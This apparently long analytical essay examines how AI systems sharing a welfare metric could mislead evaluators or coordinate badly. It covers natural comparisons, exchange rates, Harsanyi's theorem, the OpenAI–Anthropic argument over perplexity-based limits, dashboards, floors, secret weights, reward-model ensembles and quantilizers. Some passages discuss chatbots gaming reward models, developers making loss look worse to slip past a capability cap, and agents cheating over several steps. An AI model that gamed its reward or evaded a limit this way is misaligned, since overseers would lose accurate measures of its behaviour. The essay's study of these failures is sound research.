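Governments report the national income statistics used to evaluate them. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP with the brightness of each country's lights at night, which satellites record and governments have little reason to manipulate. Economies generally get brighter as they grow. For the same increase in brightness, authoritarian governments reported more growth than democratic ones, and the difference was larger where they had a stronger incentive to exaggerate. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate their annual growth by as much as 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grows by 3% might report about 4%.

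Night-time lights are a much cruder measure of an economy than GDP, since they miss most of what happens in an office or on a farm. They are useful as a check because nobody was trying to increase them. For the same reason, a rough measure of welfare that no AI system optimizes could reveal more about those systems than a refined one that they all optimize.

### When no comparison group remains

Besides satellite data, Martínez's method requires some governments to report growth more honestly than others, because their figures show how much growth normally accompanies a given increase in light. Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with 3% growth in honest countries and a reported 4% in dishonest ones. Economists can detect the exaggeration from the extra percentage point. If every government exaggerated to the same degree, a 10% increase in light would go with reported growth of 4% everywhere,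 and economists would take that for the normal relationship.

If every AI system pursued the same welfare metric, researchers would have no comparison group for measuring the systems' effect. Suppose some cities use systems that optimize the metric and other, similar cities don't. Over five years, life satisfaction rises by 0.30 points in the cities with the systems and by 0.25 in the others. The systems probably account for the difference of 0.05, and something else, such as a growing economy, accounts for the rest. If all the cities had used the systems, researchers would have seen only the rise of 0.30, and the developers could have taken credit for all of it. The systems could even be doing harm while the metric rises. If satisfaction would have risen by 0.40 without them, they reduced the gain by 0.10 points.

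Ruan and colleagues propose staggering the introduction of an AI system, which would give researchers a comparison group, but only until the last people adopt the system. That is long enough to measure effects that appear within a year but too short for effects that build up slowly, such as a loss of skill at making friends.

People who refuse to use AI would be a poor comparison group. They may differ from everyone else in age, income or temperament, and the systems would affect them anyway. A woman who never talks to a chatbot may hear from her friends less often because they talk to one. Comparing present ratings with past ones is also difficult because, as Prati and Senik's results suggest, people may no longer mean the same thing by a 7.

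A randomized experiment could not fully restore what had been lost. Ibrahim and colleagues detected the effect of flattery on people's satisfaction with their social lives by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. If every chatbot had been flattering people for twenty years, researchers could still build a neutral one and assign volunteers to it for three weeks, but the volunteers would judge it, and their friends, by standards they had formed during those years.

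## What a common metric does for coordination

A common metric can help AI systems work together, and it can also help people judge them. Two systems that value things differently can waste money overall, even if each spends its own budget perfectly by its own metric.

### The gain from one exchange rate

Suppose a town gives two AI systems £100,000 a year each to divide between health and income support for the same residents. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. Spending h thousand pounds on health adds √h points of health, and y thousand pounds on income support adds √y points of income. System A counts a point of health as worth three points of income, and System B does the reverse.

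System A maximizes 3√h + √y, where h and y are the amounts spent on health and income, in thousands of pounds, and h + y = 100. At the maximum, a little more money would add the same amount to the total whether it went to health or income, so 3/(2√h) = 1/(2√y), which gives h = 9y. System A therefore spends £90,000 on health and £10,000 on income, and System B spends £10,000 on health and £90,000 on income. If both systems gave health points and income points equal weight, each would spend £50,000 on health and £50,000 on income.

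| | Health points | Income points |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 9.49 | 3.16 |
| System B | 3.16 | 9.49 |
| Total with different rates | 12.65 | 12.65 |
| Total if both count points equally | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Under the common rate, the residents get 12% more of both goods for the same money. System A had spent so much on health that its last £1,000 added only about 0.05 points, while System B could have added 0.16 points with the same sum. A similar gain is available whenever two systems with the same opportunities trade goods off at different rates. The systems can get it without negotiating, because each can apply the common rate on its own.

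Agreeing on a rate removes this waste even if the rate is wrong, but the loss from using a wrong rate can be just as large. If both systems used System A's rate, they would produce 19.0 points of health and 6.3 of income. If a point of health is really worth the same as a point of income, the total is 25.3, which is no better than when the systems use different rates.

The example also depends on both systems serving the same residents. If System A served retired people who valued health three times as much as income, and System B served young parents who valued income three times as much as health, the different rates would be right. Moving to equal weights would lower the retired group's welfare, measured by its own values, from 3 × 9.49 + 3.16 = 31.6 to 3 × 7.07 + 7.07 = 28.3, and the parents would lose just as much.

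### Years of life per dollar

American safety policy offers evidence of how much can be lost when decisions use different exchange rates between money and years of life. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control.

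Such a range does harm when the country adopts expensive measures and leaves cheap ones underused. Tengs's report for the NCPA, an American think tank, found no relationship between a measure's cost-effectiveness and how widely it was used. Screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life and reached only 80% of them. Control of radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life and was fully in force. Moving $45,000 from the plants to the screening would have given the children 192 more years of life in total, while the people near the plants would have lost about three days at the report's rates.

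Tengs, working with John Graham and a team at Harvard, had enough data on 185 of the measures to estimate the effect of reallocating all the money. These measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same amount on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham put the loss at about 60,000 lives a year, which works out to between ten and eleven years per life.

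The better selection follows a single rule, which is to fund only measures that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life saved. An agency that regulates factories and another that screens babies could both apply that cutoff without consulting each other. Other sensible-sounding rules save fewer years of life. In a smaller exercise with ten measures and $210 million, funding the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 9,325 years of life, compared with 8,999 for starting with those that affected the most people and 8,367 for starting with the cheapest.

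Saving all of those 60,000 lives would be hard in practice. Part of the money is spent by companies to comply with regulations, and repealing a rule about phosphorus plants would not transfer the plants' savings to clinics. The estimate also counts only years of life. Tengs acknowledges that seat belts prevent injuries as well as deaths, and that environmental rules protect ecosystems, so some of the spending that looks wasteful bought benefits the measure leaves out. But the phosphorus rule cost more than 20,000 times as much per year of life as the screening, and it is hard to think of an omitted benefit large enough to make up for that.

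### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument for a single scale. His theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which are options with various possible outcomes of known probability.

It makes three assumptions. Each person ranks lotteries coherently, in the sense of expected utility theory: the person can compare any two, never ranks them in a circle, doesn't reverse a firm preference because of a tiny change in probability, and doesn't change their mind about two lotteries when both are mixed with the same third one. A number uᵢ can then represent how person i ranks each lottery. Society's ranking is coherent in the same way, so a number W can represent it. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Harsanyi proved that society's score must then be a weighted sum of the people's scores:

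W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

If society also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, every weight can be positive.

The indifference assumption means that W depends only on the list of people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities from the two lotteries, and society's score is halfway between its two scores. A biased coin gives the corresponding weighted averages. Since W preserves all these averages, it must be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

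Harsanyi's theorem implies that a regulator whose decisions about AI systems fit no set of weights on people's welfare must sometimes be incoherent or ignore what everyone agrees on. This supports using a common scale to add up welfare across people, but not to combine health, income and friendship into a measure of each person's welfare. Ruan and colleagues' Return on Flourishing needs weights for both.

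The theorem doesn't determine the weights either. Multiplying one person's uᵢ by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves every decision unchanged, so somebody still has to judge how one person's gain compares with another's.

Harsanyi read his theorem as a case for utilitarianism, the view that society should maximize total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in his theorem represent how people choose between gambles, which need not match how well off they are. Suppose people are cautious about gambling with their wellbeing, so they choose the gamble with the highest expected square root of wellbeing. Two people with wellbeing of 1 and 9 have a total of 10, and two with 4 each have a total of 8, so a utilitarian prefers the unequal pair. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula adds the square roots, which gives 4 for both pairs (1 + 3 and 2 + 2), so it ranks them as equally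 good. A utilitarian can reply that people's willingness to gamble is the best evidence of how much each amount of wellbeing is worth to them. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The economist Peter Diamond doubted that society's choices should be coherent in Harsanyi's sense. If one dose of a drug could save either Ann or Bob, and society has no reason to favor either, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that it should be indifferent between giving the dose to Ann and tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

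### When every system has the same payoff

AI systems that agree about what is good still have to act without knowing exactly what the others will do. In game theory, a common-payoff game is a game in which every player receives the same payoff from each outcome.

In a common-payoff game, the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing only its own action, every player would gain, so the outcome would not have been the best. The two firms hiring from Ada, Ben and Cal could not stay at the best arrangement, in which only one of them buys the shared ranking, because each cared only about its own hire. If both had cared about the total value of their hires, neither would have had a reason to leave it.

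But worse equilibria can remain. Suppose one AI system decides when a hospital sends patients home, and another decides when carers visit them. Patients do best if both happen in the morning, because that leaves time to fix problems before night. The table gives the welfare score both systems receive.

| | Carers visit in the morning | Carers visit in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharges in the morning | 10 | 0 |
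| Hospital discharges in the afternoon | 0 | 6 |

If both systems start with afternoons, they score 6, and either one would lower the score to 0 by switching alone. They can therefore stay with afternoons indefinitely, even though mornings would score 10 on the metric they share. If the hospital's system assigns probability p to morning visits, it expects 10p from morning discharges and 6(1 − p) from afternoon ones, so it should switch only when p is above 3/8. After years of afternoon visits, p would be very small.

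Communication solves this problem. The hospital's system can announce that it will switch on Monday, and the carers' system has good reason to believe it, since neither can gain by misleading the other. If their goals conflicted, the carers' system would have to allow for a bluff.

AI systems that use the same metric do not necessarily have a common payoff. Two personal AI assistants might both maximize WELLBYs and still compete for the last doctor's appointment, because each counts only its own user's WELLBYs. They have a common payoff only if each counts everyone's welfare, but a company might struggle to sell an assistant that gives up its user's appointment to a sicker stranger.

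### Matching and dividing up work

The two hiring firms would also have to decide which of them buys the ranking. Sharing a payoff doesn't settle this, and systems that reason alike may both buy it or both leave it to the other.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well language models and people handle both kinds of problem. They asked 301 Americans and 16 models to complete tasks such as naming a city, a color or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and others for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

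| What earned the reward | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| The same answer | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Different answers | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When rewarded for giving different answers, copies of a model agreed less than half as often as they did without that incentive. But the models still failed to differ in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for people. The models were much better than people at matching. For example, few models named 1 when any number would do, but 79% of the models' answers were 1 when they had to match.

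Results varied greatly between models. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Models that reason before answering did better as a group. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but if two copies judge the same answer to be obscure, they can still both choose it.

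In theory, choosing at random is a simple way to differ. Two players who each pick one of 26 letters at random will differ 25 times out of 26. Ballestero and colleagues found that models differed more often when told to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, also helped them differ but made them worse at matching. These tests date from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

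Random choice is a poor substitute for assigned roles when some jobs matter more than others. Suppose two copies of an AI relief planner each send a team to one of two flooded villages. Help is worth 10 points in one village and 8 in the other, and a second team adds nothing. If the teams split up, the total is 18. If both go to the worse-hit village, it is 10. Copies that cannot communicate, and have nothing to tell them apart, can do no better than to go there with some probability q each. The expected total is

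10[1 − (1 − q)²] + 8(1 − q²) = 8 + 20q − 18q²

This is highest, at about 13.6, when q = 5/9. Numbering the planners in advance and sending the first to the worse-hit village would bring it back to 18 without changing the metric.

Systems that share a goal can also make different choices if they have different information. In Ezaki and colleagues' freight simulation, where showing carriers' remaining capacity spread the loads out, each agent saw its own list of carriers, drawn at random from a pool of 20. With models from OpenAI and Google, crowding rose steeply once the lists had more than about ten carriers, while Anthropic's model showed no such rise. Shuffling the lists had no clear effect.

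Mixing models made answers much more varied in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment but had no clear effect on the freight market. This is probably because a question such as "name a color" has no best answer, whereas any model that can read prices and ratings will favor a cheap, reliable carrier. AI systems with a common welfare metric would be more like the freight agents, because they would all have the same reason to favor whatever scored highest.

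### A dispute over one measure

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over whether AI companies could coordinate around a single measure of how capable their models were. The companies ran into several of the same problems that a shared welfare metric would raise.

According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. This was partly why it wanted a common standard. It had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

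They suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then test it on text it has not seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

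OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for the measure about a week earlier. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A general measure is attractive because nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of.

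Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practice tasks and receive rewards. The table compares four OpenAI models using figures from Kaplan's article, as reported in Chinese by IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of an index from the research group Epoch AI.

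| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

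In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of those models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially since a cap would push developers to look for gains elsewhere.

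Kaplan expects that shift and thinks it would be dangerous. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on the article, explains that he considers reinforcement learning more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore move effort into a riskier kind of training. A similar effect occurs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where optimizing the attributes in a proxy comes at the expense of those outside it.

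Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Pachocki is right that research teams have worked for years to lower perplexity and that doing so has kept making models more intelligent. But those teams wanted better models and would only have fooled themselves with a misleadingly low number, whereas developers under a limit would benefit from a misleadingly high one. A measure's good record as a target is therefore weak evidence that it would work as a limit, and the same caution applies to a welfare metric that moves from research into regulation.

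The companies' numbers are also not directly comparable yet. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two published curves can be compared. OpenAI's figures come from predicting its internal code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) but still thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several.

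The two companies are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan would track loss together with the abilities of fully trained models, their capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. They disagree mostly about how much weight to give loss. A welfare metric would be harder to agree on, because far more people would have a stake in it and they would disagree about what it should represent. But proposing limits was useful even before anyone agreed to one, because it led two competitors to publish figures that AI companies rarely share.

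## Designs that share a measure without making it the only target

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted to rely on perplexity alone, and AI developers could likewise use the same information about people's lives without building every system to maximize the same welfare metric. Existing proposals do this in quite different ways, and each leaves some of the original problem unsolved.

### Thirty-one indicators and no total

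A dashboard reports several indicators side by side without combining them into one score. In May 2025 the UN secretary-general appointed a group of economists and statisticians, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, to recommend what to measure besides GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and the planet, including deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions. Fourteen describe how people live now, including healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. Six measure inequality and poverty, and six measure what a society leaves to future generations, such as natural assets and trust between people. Nearly half of the 31 come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so most countries already have much of the data.

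Such designs are attractive for AI because developers could share measurements without weighting them the same way. A health assistant and a social planner could use the same loneliness figures but respond to them differently, so one developer's mistake about the importance of friendship would not affect every system.

A dashboard of indicators rarely settles a choice by itself, because it does so only when one option is at least as good as the other on every indicator. Suppose two policies are equally likely to come out ahead on each indicator, independently of the rest. With five indicators, one policy beats the other on all five about once in 16 times. With 31, this happens about once in a billion times. Real indicators tend to move together, which makes this more likely, but somebody will usually have to weigh gains on some indicators against losses on others.

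Anyone who uses a dashboard to make decisions gives weights to its indicators, whether or not they write them down. A minister who accepts the loss of one point of relationships for two points of health implicitly values a point of relationships at less than two points of health. The same minister may imply the opposite a week later without anyone noticing. An AI system that uses a dashboard must also make such trade-offs. If many developers build on the same few language models, their systems could have similar unwritten weights, which auditors would find harder to dispute than a published formula.

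The UN group accepts that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others decline, and that GDP is influential partly because it is a single figure. Participants in the group's consultations warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default, which was also Haq's reason for wanting one crude index.

The group recommends developing a few headline indicators to publish alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on which ones. They describe two candidates, each a single number. The first is household income per person, adjusted for how equally people share it. The second starts from that figure and reduces it when health, the environment or another dimension falls short of a benchmark. The obstacle is again choosing the weights. The group calls equal weights, which the Human Development Index uses, "essentially arbitrary",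 while weights based on people's own preferences are hard to estimate. It asks the UN to consider setting up a scientific committee to continue the work.

For now, the dashboard would work better for audits than as a target because several of its indicators arrive two to four years late. No AI system could train on them from day to day. The delay also means a system could do harm for years before the indicators moved.

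### Making losses harder to offset

Designers who want one score can choose a formula that penalizes imbalance. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, described in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), uses such a formula. Its 1,229 questions test language models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, and others ask for advice in realistic situations. AI judges playing the part of experts rate the advice on every relevant dimension, so financial advice can lose marks for its effect on character.

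The benchmark combines its scores on seven dimensions using a geometric mean, which is the seventh root of their product. The table compares this with the ordinary arithmetic mean for three invented models.

| Scores out of 100 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 on all seven dimensions | 70 | 70 |
| 90 on six dimensions, 10 on relationships | 78.6 | 65.8 |
| 90 on six dimensions, 0 on relationships | 77.1 | 0 |

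The second model scores well above the first on the arithmetic mean but below it on the geometric mean. For the second model, one more point on relationships raises the geometric mean about as much as nine more points on health. A point on either raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount.

The geometric mean also avoids the weighted sum's problem with units. If the designers scored relationships from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, every model's result would be divided by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same. The position of zero still matters, though. If they added 50 points to every score, the second model would beat the first by 124 to 120.

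A geometric mean makes it harder to trade one score for another but doesn't prevent it. Doubling one score makes up for halving another. The second model could let relationships fall from 10 to 5.3 and keep its overall result by raising the other six scores from 90 to 100. Only a fall to zero can't be offset by gains in other scores.

The formula also gives whoever picks the dimensions a great deal of influence, because a low score on one dimension pulls down the whole score. The best of 28 models scored 72, and faith, character and meaning were among the weakest dimensions. The six dimensions other than faith come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. VanderWeele considered religious community a pathway to flourishing and not a component of it, and the benchmark's designers added faith. A religious person could fairly reply that leaving faith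 out is also a choice, since it gives faith a weight of zero. The benchmark rates models' answers, not how those answers affect users. Hilliard and colleagues also exclude from its scope risks that emerge only when models operate at scale or interact with other systems.

A floor is stricter, because a floor of 40 on every dimension would fail the second model whatever its average. Ruan and colleagues include floors among five conditions that an AI system should meet before anyone expands its use. The system must improve flourishing overall compared with what would have happened without it. No dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must hold under reasonable changes to the weights and measures, and no feasible alternative may do better. In their hypothetical example, a firm's AI system raises output by 15% and cuts errors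 by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The firm would have to redesign the jobs before expanding the system's use, however large the gain in output.

Floors, or minimum levels for the attributes a metric omits, can prevent much of the damage from an incomplete metric. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's social media example, maximizing only revenue and engagement left total utility at 14.1 when 20 was possible. If the designers had set a floor of 3 on each of the neglected attributes, diversity and community wellbeing, revenue and engagement would have stopped at 6.4 each. Total utility would have ended at 18.8, avoiding about four fifths of the loss.

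The system would still push both neglected attributes down to exactly 3, because it gains nothing by leaving them higher. A floor can protect only attributes that the designers know matter and can measure. Floors can also conflict. In a severe recession, there may be no policy that keeps both household income and public services above their minimums, and the designers would then need a rule for deciding which floor to break.

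### Keeping the weights secret

Schools keep exam questions secret because students who knew them would study nothing else. A regulator could similarly tell AI developers that it will judge their effects on welfare, but not exactly how. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analyzed this idea in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the employer wants effort on both. A worker who doesn't know how much each task will count has a reason to work on both.

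Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between improving its users' health and improving their friendships. One unit adds either 1.2 points to health or 1 point to friendships. If a regulator publishes a score that counts both equally, each unit raises the score more when it goes to health. The developer therefore puts all ten units into health, and users gain 12 points for health and none for friendships.

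Now suppose the regulator secretly picks one of the two measures, with equal odds, and rewards the developer on that measure alone. A developer that cares only about its average reward still spends everything on health, because the average is the same as before. A cautious developer hedges. If it values a reward at the square root of its size, it chooses the amount x to spend on health that maximizes

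√(1.2x) + √(10 − x)

The answer is x = 12/2.2, or about 5.5 units. Health then rises by 6.5 points and friendships by 4.5.

Secrecy therefore works by exposing developers to risk. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that it is more likely to beat a transparent scheme when the people under it strongly dislike risk, when they only slightly prefer one task to the other, and when the tasks are worth much more together than apart. Some companies may fit that description, but AI systems fit it poorly because reinforcement learning normally trains them to maximize their average reward. A system trained this way would put all ten units into health. For a secret draw to have the same effect, developers would have to build an aversion to risk into the reward.

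Published scores can also reveal secret weights. If a metric has six weights that add up to 1, a developer that knows its systems' scores on each dimension can usually work out all six weights from five published totals. The regulator would have to keep changing the weights, and then nobody could compare this year's totals with last year's.

The larger problem is that people cannot object to secret weights. A company that loses a contract cannot check whether the regulator treated it fairly, and citizens cannot argue that their friendships count for too little. Ruan and colleagues want institutions to set weights and thresholds openly, with the participation of the people affected, which rules out lasting secrecy. As a compromise, a regulator could publish a long list of measures and the odds of drawing each, make the draw only after developers have finished their work, and then announce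 the result. People could dispute the list, and developers could not prepare for a particular draw, but developers could still safely neglect anything missing from the list.

### Several proxies from the same data

Developers can also optimize several proxies at once. They might train five reward models on the same human comparisons, each from a different random starting point, and reward a chatbot based on the lowest of the five scores. An answer that exploits a quirk of one reward model will then usually score poorly on another. When Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in experiments like Gao and colleagues', it greatly reduced the fall in the gold score (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023).

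Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* They found that ensembles of reward models worked better when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Even the more varied ensembles did not stop chatbots from gaming the reward, because all the members made some of the same errors. Taking the lowest score guards against errors particular to one proxy, but not against errors that all the proxies share.

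In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out how much variety developers can get from one dataset. They consider several decision-makers, such as banks, whose models all learn from the same data, and ask how likely all the models are to wrongly reject the same person.

Such a failure may occur because the dataset contains nobody like the applicant, or because the training started from unlucky random numbers. Retraining with new random numbers helps only in the second case.

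If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, the chance that a dataset of 1,000 people includes none of its members is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. When that happens, all the banks' models may reject every qualified member of the group, however many they train. Reducing the chance to 1% takes a dataset of about 4,600 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ to reduce the risk of joint failure to γ.

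When the random numbers are to blame, the news is better. Suppose a training method misjudges a particular applicant 10% of the time. Suppose also that when developers fix the random numbers and change the dataset, the prediction for that applicant stays the same at least 99% of the time. This property is a form of replicability. The theorem then implies that for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that five new runs all misjudge the applicant is at most

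(2 × 0.1 + √0.01)⁵ = 0.3⁵

or about 0.24%. It is surprising that a demand for stability should produce variety. The explanation is that if the prediction hardly depends on the dataset, the errors must come mostly from the random numbers, which differ between runs.

Training models on separate data is usually a better remedy. If each of five models learned from its own dataset of the original size, the chance that all five misjudged the applicant would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Even with a fixed amount of data, training two models on separate halves can lead to fewer joint failures than training one model on everything and using it twice, though each model will often be less accurate on its own.

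A shared foundation model can undo part of this gain. Suppose half of all possible foundation models lead to systems that misjudge our applicant 20% of the time, and the other half lead to systems that never do. Three systems with separate foundation models all misjudge the applicant with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the three systems share a foundation model, that probability rises to 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.4%.

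All of these results assume that the labels in the training data are correct, which is doubtful for a welfare metric. Pooling scores worked well in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, but if the labels are survey answers, neither pooled scores nor separate datasets would correct the error about people like Ines, whose answers barely change.

### Choosing a good option instead of the best

Most of the trouble with proxies comes from options with extreme scores, so a system might do better to stop short of them. A quantilizer does this by chance. It starts from a collection of options that people already trust, such as the plans that human advisers would write for a client. It ranks them by the metric, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. Leaving aside ties at the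 threshold, an option x that makes the cut has probability

Q(x) = P(x) / q

where P(x) is its probability in the original collection. All other options have probability zero.

No option can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, and the expected harm cannot exceed 1/q times the harm the human advisers would do. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 scores very highly but would ruin the client. A system that takes the highest scorer among a million plans may well choose one of the hundred or so ruinous ones. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% chooses a ruinous plan at most 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected them.

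Quantilizers have another advantage when many systems share a metric. If a hundred maximizers faced the same options, they would all choose the same ruinous plan, whereas a hundred quantilizers that drew separately would choose at most one ruinous plan on average.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the original collection, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted collection would come from. Human advisers have prejudices too, and no record of human plans exists for a task nobody has done before. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a system keeps the top 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of ten choices can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under human advisers.

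*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because weakening optimization restricts a system's good plans as much as its bad ones. The paper is more favorable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents on immediate approval of each step, ignoring later outcomes, and the agents did not learn to cheat in ways that took several steps. A system optimizing a welfare metric would lose a lot from this restriction, since many of the best things in life, such as an education or a long friendship, bring much of their benefit late.

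Another way to avoid extremes is to aim for a range instead of a maximum. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes this idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described pursuing a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. An AI adviser could keep a client's sleep, debts and time with friends within agreed ranges and leave the rest to the client. Once the client sleeps enough, the adviser has no reason to seek more sleep, so it never reaches the extremes where the measure stops tracking welfare. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) studies related systems that try to meet several criteria on average without maximizing any of them.

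Somebody still has to decide which variables need a range. Heylighen argues that anyone who starts listing the relevant values keeps finding more, and that people are unaware of many of their own. Setting a range also might not prevent maximizing, because a system told to stay within it might maximize the probability of staying there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine that must make exactly one million paperclips but can never completely rule out a counting error. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks designers could probably avoid this by rounding off the machine's estimate of its success, or by applying a small penalty for every further action.

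### Leaving the objective uncertain

Eckersley's own proposal is to make AI systems uncertain about which outcomes are better. It rests on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them begins with four principles that most people find plausible:

- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
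- Making everyone happier and also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- If a small group is well off and a large enough group is badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a level slightly above that of the badly off group.
- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and happier than anyone in the second, the first is better.

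No ranking of all possible populations can satisfy all four principles. Suppose a million people with welfare of 90 are a population of the kind the first principle describes. Raise their welfare to 91 and add a huge number of people with welfare of 1. By the second principle, the result is no worse. By the third, if the added group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everyone to have welfare of 2. By the fourth, it would be better still for everyone to have welfare of 3. So an enormous population at 3 is better than the original million at 90. But lives at 3 are barely worth living, so the first principle implies that the original million are at least as good, which is a contradiction.

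Any metric that ranks all populations must therefore break one of the principles. Adding up everyone's welfare breaks the first, and averaging it breaks the second. Eckersley considers it irresponsible for AI developers to choose which principle to give up while people disagree so much.

He suggests leaving some comparisons undecided. At least two of the four must stay open, because if only one did, the other three would settle it. Alternatively, the system can assign each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong, so the four probabilities of error must add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/4. In general, with a circle of n + 1 comparisons, at least one principle has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1) of being violated.

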